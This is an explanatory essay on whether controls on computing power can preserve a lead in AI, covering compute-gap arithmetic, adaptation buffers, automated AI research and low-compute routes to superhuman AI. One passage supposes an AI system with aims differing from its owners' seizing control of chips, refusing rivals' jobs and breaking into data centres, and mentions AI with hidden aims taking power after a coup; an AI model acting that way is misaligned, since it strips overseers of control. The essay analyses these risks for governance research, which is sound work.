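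The two developers in the "Meek Models" paper illustrate why log log growth is the dividing line. The logarithm of compute grows by 1.37 a year for the smaller developer and by 2.64 for the larger, so the ratio between these logarithms approaches 1.93 in the long run. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference of 0.66, so on a log log measure the gap rises towards 0.66 and does not close. On any measure that grows much faster, the gap keeps widening. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure that converges when compute grows exponentially also converges when compute grows only as a power of time.

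Fogelson and colleagues think a measure that is linear in log compute may describe underlying ability better than test scores do. They cite Ho and colleagues, who combined many tests into a single index and found that it rose roughly linearly with log compute. The table applies such a measure to the same two developers, with one point for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Its last column shows how long the smaller developer, still spending $1,000, would take to match the larger developer's model of that year.

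| Year | Larger developer's spending | Gap in loss | Gap in points (log compute) | Delay for the smaller developer (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 8.3 | 14.0 |

The gap on the log measure grows by 0.55 points every year, and the delay grows too, while the gap in loss rises and then falls. By year ten, the smaller developer is closer to the leader in loss than it was in year three, but more than three times as far behind in time. A shrinking gap in loss or test scores therefore does not mean that the follower is about to catch up with the leader's latest model.

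The last row also shows that the pattern cannot continue for long, because few companies could spend $195 billion on one training run. Fogelson and colleagues note that spending has grown exponentially because revenue has kept up with it, and that this may stop. If the larger developer's budget levelled off, the delay would stop growing and the gap on the log measure would stay the same, but the gap in loss would still go to zero.

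METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues compared a frontier developer with one whose spending stays at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023. They assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, the rate METR first reported. Under their published assumptions, after three and a half years the frontier model would complete 83% of one-hour tasks and the smaller developer's model 49%. By 2033 the difference would be under three percentage points, because both would complete nearly all of them. But the frontier model's time horizon would by then be about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, compared with 67 hours for the smaller developer's model. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates rather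 than forecasts.

A customer who only needs one-hour tasks would have little reason to pay for the frontier model in 2033, but a year-long project would require it.

### Which capabilities have a ceiling

The same choice of measure arises in other fields. The pairs below follow examples that Fogelson and colleagues discuss.

| Activity | Measure with a ceiling | Measure without a clear ceiling |
|---|---|---|
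| Answering test questions | Share answered correctly | Reliability, counted as 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on |
| Chess | Chance of beating a human champion | Strength against other programs |
| Software engineering | Success on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task the model can complete |
| Hacking | Ability to reproduce a particular attack | Number of targets, speed, success against active defenders |

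In chess, it once took IBM's special-purpose computer Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, but a cheap phone can now beat any human player. Extra compute no longer matters for beating humans, though a program with much more of it may still beat one with less.

Reliability is a less obvious case, because it seems to have a ceiling of 100%. Fogelson and colleagues show that when errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to excess loss. The smaller developer's model in the table would then make about 1.8 times as many errors as the larger one's in year three and about seven times as many in year ten. Most users will not care if both models are nearly always right, but a company running a process with thousands of consecutive steps will care a great deal, because one error may ruin the whole thing.

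Many of the capabilities that people most want to keep from others have thresholds. Once a model can do the task reliably, most of the harm is already possible, and better models may add little. Fogelson and colleagues give as examples reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. They conclude that compute controls work as a delay for these capabilities. They think other dangerous capabilities may keep improving with compute, such as how many systems an attacker can break into and how quickly.

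Compute controls are therefore probably better at keeping a state ahead in open-ended competition than at keeping a particular weapon from a small group. In the case of weapons, the controller needs to use the delay to do something useful before it ends.

### What a delay is worth

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts their fears about misuse but thinks indefinite denial would fail. She compares it to trying to control nuclear weapons if making one took less and less uranium. Inspectors would have to check more and more people,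 as they would under the MIRI treaty's falling threshold.

In her view, governments should use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. They can lengthen it by slowing the spread of a capability somewhat, for instance by having developers delay the open release of new models. They can also start preparing earlier by testing the best models for dangerous abilities and forecasting which abilities will come next. Starting a year earlier helps defenders as much as delaying attackers by a year, and it requires less control over others.

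*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the same idea, adaptation, more exactly, as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controlling who develops and uses AI, because such control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

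Computer security probably offers the best use of a delay. The leader's model can find flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners can repair them, before others have models good enough to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader with more chips could run many more copies of its model on defence, which would help even after attackers had models of similar quality. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, often with better access to the systems being tested, and security improved. But finding a flaw quickly does not help an organisation that takes a year to install the repair. Kapoor and Narayanan concede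 that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected, and that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences caught up.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the delay will be long. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, because developers publish weights and sell access over the internet. The earlier formula produces delays of years because it assumes followers must train their own models. Both can be right, because a controller who withholds chips but lets comparable models circulate gets the shorter delay. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put most of their effort into resilience. They warn that a society relying on denial alone could suffer badly if someone suddenly found a much cheaper way to train models.

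A few months of delay might still help if defenders had already prepared. They have to start before the capability appears, and they depend on the leader to share what it learns. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report them. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few organisations can study powerful models before everyone has them. They warn that small groups can also use this window to accumulate power.

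Biological weapons are a harder case, because a better model does not necessarily help the defender. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Compute controls may also miss specialised biological models, as the example of AlphaFold 2 suggested. Pilz and colleagues put the original AlphaFold at only about 10²⁰ operations, the amount a $1,000 budget bought at the start of the "Meek Models" calculation.

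In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) argued that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He wanted to delay that as one part of a plan that also included reliable detection and the ability to prevent nearly all infections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that even a vaccine ready in a hundred days, a very ambitious goal, would come too late. The omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within a hundred days of first being sequenced, and a virus that a terrorist released at several airports at once would spread faster.

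Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at each of those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This argument is most convincing for novices. It is weaker for the skilled people Esvelt had in mind, who already have laboratory experience, although they too might need to order DNA. In either case, a delay of a year or two helps only if governments use it to set up screening and detection and stockpile protective equipment before an attack.

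Adaptation may not work at all against AI systems that nobody can control. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, since society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of facing machines more capable than itself. Pilz and colleagues argue that if the leading developers found models above some level uncontrollable and refused to deploy them, efficiency gains would keep lowering the cost of training such a model until someone less careful could afford it. The delay would help only if researchers learned to control such models in the meantime. For these models, and for weapons that greatly favour the attacker, they say governments may have to prepare ways of stopping development itself, including moratoria on particular areas of research. They doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute would fully control the spread.

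## The case that a lead grows once AI does the research

In models by Pilz et al. and Gundlach et al., better algorithms help leaders and followers at the same rate, so a leader pulls ahead only by spending more on chips. That would change if AI systems took over improving AI. The leader's chips would then produce the improvements, which the leader could keep to itself. Control over computing power would therefore become more valuable over time.

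### How months could become a large gap

Suppose a developer with many chips trains a model that can do its researchers' jobs. It keeps the model to itself and runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies find better algorithms, the developer uses those algorithms to train a better model, and that model does the next round of research faster. A rival six months behind has to rely on human researchers until it has an equivalent model, and by then the leader has had half a year of faster progress.

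Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. They mainly worry that an executive or head of state with exclusive access to such AI could seize power. They expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because training runs keep getting more expensive and governments may merge projects for security. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and will probably hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview.

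Davidson and his co-authors say that a delay of months could become an enormous gap, but they give no figure. A rough estimate can start from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which puts the recent growth in effective training compute, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is about a threefold advantage. If the leader progresses at three times the old pace during those six months, the gap at the end is a year and a half of progress at the old pace, or about thirtyfold. At ten times the old pace, the gap is five years, or 100,000-fold.

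Automation would also remove some of the ways rivals now catch up. A human researcher can move to a competitor or describe an idea at a conference, but a copy of a model stays where it is unless someone steals it. Far fewer people would need access to the best systems. Forethought warns that senior executives could demand unrestricted use of a model when the researchers who might have objected no longer work there. Control could then rest with a handful of people inside one company.

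The gap may not last. After six months the rival has automated researchers too and can accelerate in the same way. If the leader has by then run into limits on what software can do, the rival catches up, much as the smaller developer's loss caught up in the "Meek Models" calculation. To stay far ahead, the leader has to keep finding improvements or use its lead to hold the rival back. Davidson and his co-authors mention buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.

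### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Whether a project gets one depends on how long the change from human-level to far superhuman AI takes, compared with how far the leader is ahead. If the change takes weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts, but if it takes ten years, several projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought days or weeks were plausible, while Forethought expects a slower transition.

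A leader with such an advantage might not use it. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union, but did not use that lead to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom thought an AI system might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government, partly because it would not have to consider whether its subordinates were loyal.

An AI system could gain control of computing power without anyone deciding that it should. If copies of a model run a developer's research, they also decide, in practice, which experiments get chips. A system whose aims differed from its owners' could use that position to keep chips for itself, then deny them to others by refusing to run their jobs or by breaking into their data centres. Withholding chips would be an obvious move because any rival AI would need them too, and the system would face no pressure from shareholders to rent out spare capacity.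 Forethought briefly discusses a related case, in which people stage a coup with the help of AI systems that have hidden aims, and later lose power to those systems.

In this hypothetical, the system would still depend on electricity, repairs and new chips, which people in several countries supply and could withhold. It would have to persuade or force those people to cooperate, or replace them with machines. It would also have to deal with the chips it did not control. If it was determined to have no rival, it could ignore a laboratory with a few thousand chips only if it knew that those chips were too few to build one. Whether they were too few would depend largely on how much compute automated research needs.

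### Whether automated research still needs compute

AI systems doing research would need chips to run, and more chips to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which change to a training method will work. Sceptics of a rapid acceleration think these experiments will slow progress, because a developer could have a million brilliant AI researchers and still have to wait for the results.

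Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula from economics called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. It describes how much two inputs produce together and how easily one can replace the other:

*Y* = (½ *K*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is cognitive work, whether done by people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is an assumption. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is zero or higher, enough extra cognitive work can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits progress, so there is a maximum speed for a given stock of chips.

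When ρ is negative and *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, so the maximum is (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32, which Davidson rounds to about 30. Unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could then speed up progress at most about thirtyfold until someone added chips. The table applies the formula to smaller increases in cognitive work.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the cognitive work | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Maximum |
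|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whether ρ is 0 or −0.4 hardly matters for a tenfold increase, but it changes the result by a factor of more than fifty for a 100,000-fold increase. Evidence from the early stages of automation may therefore be of little use in predicting how far the process can go.

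Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI, arguing the sceptical side, used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing. Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers would become faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero.

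Davidson's most substantial reply is that an algorithm that needs half the compute lets a developer run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, so the supply of experiments, which was supposed to be fixed, grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, since small tests may mislead. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, although the large growth in the number of researchers over the same years may have hidden a weaker one.

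After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson also thinks it implausible that the maximum speed-up is less than tenfold. This is a judgement about a situation no one has experienced. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Two estimates from the laboratories

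Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data from AI developers. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They used these to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two replace each other easily if σ is above one, but a shortage of compute limits progress if σ is below one.

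When an input gets cheaper, a firm usually buys more of it. If the inputs are good substitutes, the firm buys so much more that the cheaper input's share of its budget rises. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and its share of spending rose. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, so automated researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

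They then counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. Because those models grew quickly, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with people. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

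So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment, and neither answer justifies much confidence. Adding the size of the leading models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure, as the figure of 2.58 assumes. But the figure of −0.10 rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, even though that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. The staff figures include salespeople, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

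### How large the acceleration could be

Even without a strict bottleneck, progress may slow down because good ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this with the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that better software means more or better researchers. Each doubling of software then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above one, and more time if *r* is below one, in which case the acceleration fades.

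Forethought's paper on the size of the acceleration starts from the point where a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Software progress speeds up at once by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The paper uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2. It also assumes that software can improve by a factor between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits.

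With these assumptions, the simulation gives about a 60% chance that the first year brings more than three years of ordinary AI progress, and about a 20% chance that it brings more than ten. Most of the three-year result comes from the initial jump in speed. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more compute, so software that improves eight times as fast for a year produces four years of ordinary progress even if it never speeds up further. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Feedback matters more for the ten-year result, which requires high returns that last until software is near its limits.

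The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against putting much faith in the exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and such a pause would slow the leader down. An earlier period of partial automation might already have used up some of the easiest improvements, but Forethought got similar results from a version that allows for this.

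OpenAI's growth since late 2022 suggests a lower value for *r*. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute takes two-thirds of research spending, total research input grew a little more than threefold a year, so the return on compute and labour together is just under one. Automating research with a fixed stock of chips increases only labour, which makes up a third of that input, so the return that determines whether progress accelerates is about 0.3. The two-thirds share is an estimate because laboratories do not publish the figure.

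Most of the difference between 0.3 and Forethought's 1.2 comes from two choices. Forethought reduces its estimate by a quarter to account for a fixed stock of chips, while the OpenAI calculation uses a reduction of two-thirds. With the larger reduction and no other change, Forethought's median would fall to about 0.5. Forethought also nearly triples its figure because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and because developers improve models after the main training run. The same increase would raise the OpenAI figure to about 0.9. The plausible range therefore includes values above and below one. The estimate depends mostly on how much experiments matter and how much a smarter researcher is worth, and nobody has measured either well.

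### What this means for a rival with few chips

A rival might have a copy of the leader's model but only a tenth of its chips, divided between experiments and AI researchers in the same proportion. In Davidson's formula, cutting both inputs to a tenth cuts the pace of progress to a tenth, whatever the value of ρ. Forethought assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, which hurts the leader more because it has more of them. On its central assumption, the rival would progress at about a quarter of the leader's pace.

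If experiments are a bottleneck, the rival cannot escape this position by thinking harder. With a ρ of −0.2, the leader can reach at most 32 times today's pace, and the rival 3.2 times. To go faster, the rival needs more chips, which the controller can refuse to supply. But the leader faces the same kind of limit and cannot pull away much faster than its own stock of chips grows, so it keeps its lead without necessarily gaining a decisive advantage.

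If compute is not a bottleneck and *r* stays above one, the leader could pull far ahead in the first year. Withholding further chips would not stop the rival, because it would still be accelerating on the chips it already had. The controller would have to prevent the rival from getting a good enough model, or use the first few months to stop it by other means. These conditions are the most dangerous for anyone who wants a cap, because they would let a small, hidden project become more capable every month.

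A further possibility favours those with the most chips. Some better algorithms may work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In a simple model, capability *C* depends on training compute *T* and algorithmic efficiency *A*, but improvements in *A* stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*, so capability can never rise above *T*². A rival with a tenth of the training compute would reach a ceiling a hundredth as high, even if the leader published every algorithm it found. The real relationship is surely weaker. Developers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they had ever more chips and so looked for those. AI researchers on a small cluster would have a reason to look for improvements that worked there.

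### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how close AI development is to accelerating on its own. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. In their main model this happens when three effects, multiplied together, exceed one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from a more capable model) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

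They estimate the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that scale, each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

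The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since said, in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Meeting the condition would have required about a tenfold gain.

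Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In its own survey of technical workers, METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2–4% a point. But the threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a true fourfold gain would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. Two members of Cunningham's team, writing in METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

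The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still widen a lead if the developer spends revenue from a better model on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this revenue loop out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly.

The laboratories' own figures show a steep rise in the use of AI for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that each of the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compares Claude's choices of what to do next in research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share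 of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his weblog an OpenAI chart that shows daily spending per researcher on these agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure effort, and progress may have risen much less. More lines of code can just mean wordier code, and a researcher may spend $600 a day on work of little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code by hand has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing code were 60% of a project, doing it instantly would make the project only two and a half times as fast.

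A test by METR comes closer to measuring research itself. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times, and up to $10,000 to spend. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models made only small contributions. However, the human figure is very uncertain, and it is hard to improve a program that is already highly optimised.

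Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that works on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may pick a lot of fruit on the first day and very little afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the training process but can then make little further progress until the other parts improve. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. They also think AI may accelerate in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, well before it does so in work that is harder to check. A leader with that advantage could write excellent software and still be no better than its rivals at running a war or an economy.

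Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that shortages of chips or energy will halt the trend, because it sees no flattening so far. The company has better data than outsiders, but it also has an interest in investors believing that the trend will continue.

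### The dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia

The same disagreement now divides people who want to influence American export policy. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, presents Anthropic and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as the leading voices on opposite sides. It describes full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, as not yet possible but perhaps close.

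Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States has a limited time, possibly only months, to use its advantage in computing power before AI does the research. They warn that any delay in tightening controls could let China catch up when a lead matters most. They also want developers to slow down so that safety work can keep pace, and they think the United States can do this without losing its lead only if controls slow China too. Huang and his allies regard AI that helps to build AI as an ordinary step in development. They expect tighter controls to make China produce its own chips sooner, and they would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

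Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Their factual claims conflict less than the policies they favor. Even if Huang is right that full automation will bring no sudden break, a large advantage in compute would still let American laboratories do more research every year. Chip controls could also come too late if Anthropic is right about a sudden break, because a rival might already have a capable model and enough chips to run it.

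The case for tighter controls also depends on how much a wider gap in computing power would slow China down. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times China's computing power to twelve. If that halved the chips available to Chinese researchers, Forethought's assumption about parallel work implies that each step of their research would take about 50 percent longer. That delay could decide a race between two sides a few months apart, but it would not keep China from finishing.

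## The case that superhuman AI could be built without large computing power

A minority of researchers think the first superhuman AI may need very few chips, whereas the arguments so far have assumed it will need a great many. These researchers expect someone to find a different kind of algorithm that learns far more from far less computing, and to build superhuman AI on hardware that no government would think to register. *N* in the condition for a cap would then fall below any *E* that a controller could enforce, possibly in a single step.

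*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI capability. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that might one day learn the way brains do. He guesses that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect today's language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

### Byrnes's argument

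The argument has five premises:

1. A much better learning algorithm than today's is possible, because the human brain already runs one. A single brain design, little changed since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.
2. Such an algorithm needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could also train it.
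3. Language models lack this algorithm, and making them larger will not supply it. Byrnes expects that they will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.
4. Researchers can find the algorithm by experimenting with toy models and publishing what they learn, as many already do.
5. Once a version of it does anything impressive, a superhuman version is only 0–30 person-years of work away, and at most about two years.

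He concludes that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world would then be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running would be only slightly useful.

Of Byrnes's three claims, the one about computing power matters most to the question of control. If it is true, rules about data centres won't cover the project, even if he is wrong about language models and speed. Whether those other two claims are true determines how much warning people get. For instance, if language models became superhuman first, whoever controlled computing power would already have superhuman AI when someone found an algorithm that needs little computing power.

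Byrnes estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his estimate implies roughly 2 × 10²². Ten H100s at their rated speed could perform that many in twelve days, which fits his expectation that researchers would use about ten such chips for a couple of weeks. One gaming card would need between eight months and eight years, depending on how well the algorithm suited the card's fastest kind of arithmetic. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would require inspectors to approve a run of this size. But ten H100s are too few to require registration, so the inspectors would have no reason to visit.

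Byrnes does not defend his claim about language models in the essay, and it has since become harder to defend. Language models now do a growing share of AI research, including making some choices about what to try next. Nobody has reported a language model passing Byrnes's own test, which is to build a billion-dollar company alone. But the more of a researcher's job these models can do, the less reason there is to think that superhuman AI requires a wholly different algorithm.

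### What the brain suggests about hardware

The main evidence that little hardware could be enough comes from estimates of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways to estimate this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He gives most weight to counting the signals that pass between brain cells.

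Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the steps. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the brain's synapses together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he thinks the computing needed for learning probably fits within that range too.

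Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Both are estimates of how much computing power is sufficient, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

The other methods show how rough these estimates are. One of them scales up from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, to the whole brain. An old estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina leads to 10¹²–10¹⁵ for the brain, while newer models of the retina lead to 10¹⁶–10²⁰. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

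In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes settles on 10¹⁴ operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. He considers even this figure generous, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate its cells. He compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. Reproducing its circuits exactly required a computer a thousand times as fast, but rougher imitations played the same games well on ordinary computers of the 1990s.

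One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, twice Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The table compares that chip with several estimates of the brain's computing power. Its last two columns treat the first thirty years of a person's life as a training run.

| Operations per second to match a brain | H100s needed to run it | Operations in 30 years | Time for ten H100s to perform them |
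|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 0.005 | 10²² | 6 days |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 0.05 | 10²³ | 8 weeks |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 0.5 | 10²⁴ | 18 months |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 50 | 10²⁶ | 150 years |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% chance of needing more) | 500,000 | 10³⁰ | 1.5 million years |

By the central estimate, the human brain does about a twentieth as much computing in its first thirty years as was used to train GPT-4. One comment on *Foom & Doom 1* puts a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 to rent in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. On most of these estimates, a small company can already afford the hardware for a lifetime of learning, but the algorithm is missing.

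The same numbers can also be used to argue that superhuman AI needs large computing power. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that thirty years of human learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, and points out that artificial networks trained with that much computing already capture a good deal of human intelligence. On this reading, today's methods are not wildly wasteful, human-level AI takes about as much computing as training GPT-4 did, and superintelligence takes far more.

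### Why running a mind is easier than making one

Hardware that can run a mind may be far too weak to train one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for seventy years would finish about 250,000.

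Byrnes answers that people learn with much less computing than that. A person takes twenty years to become a competent engineer, so the brain does only about twenty times as much computing in that time as in one year of engineering work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. Byrnes admits that he cannot explain the difference well, beyond saying that different algorithms behave differently.

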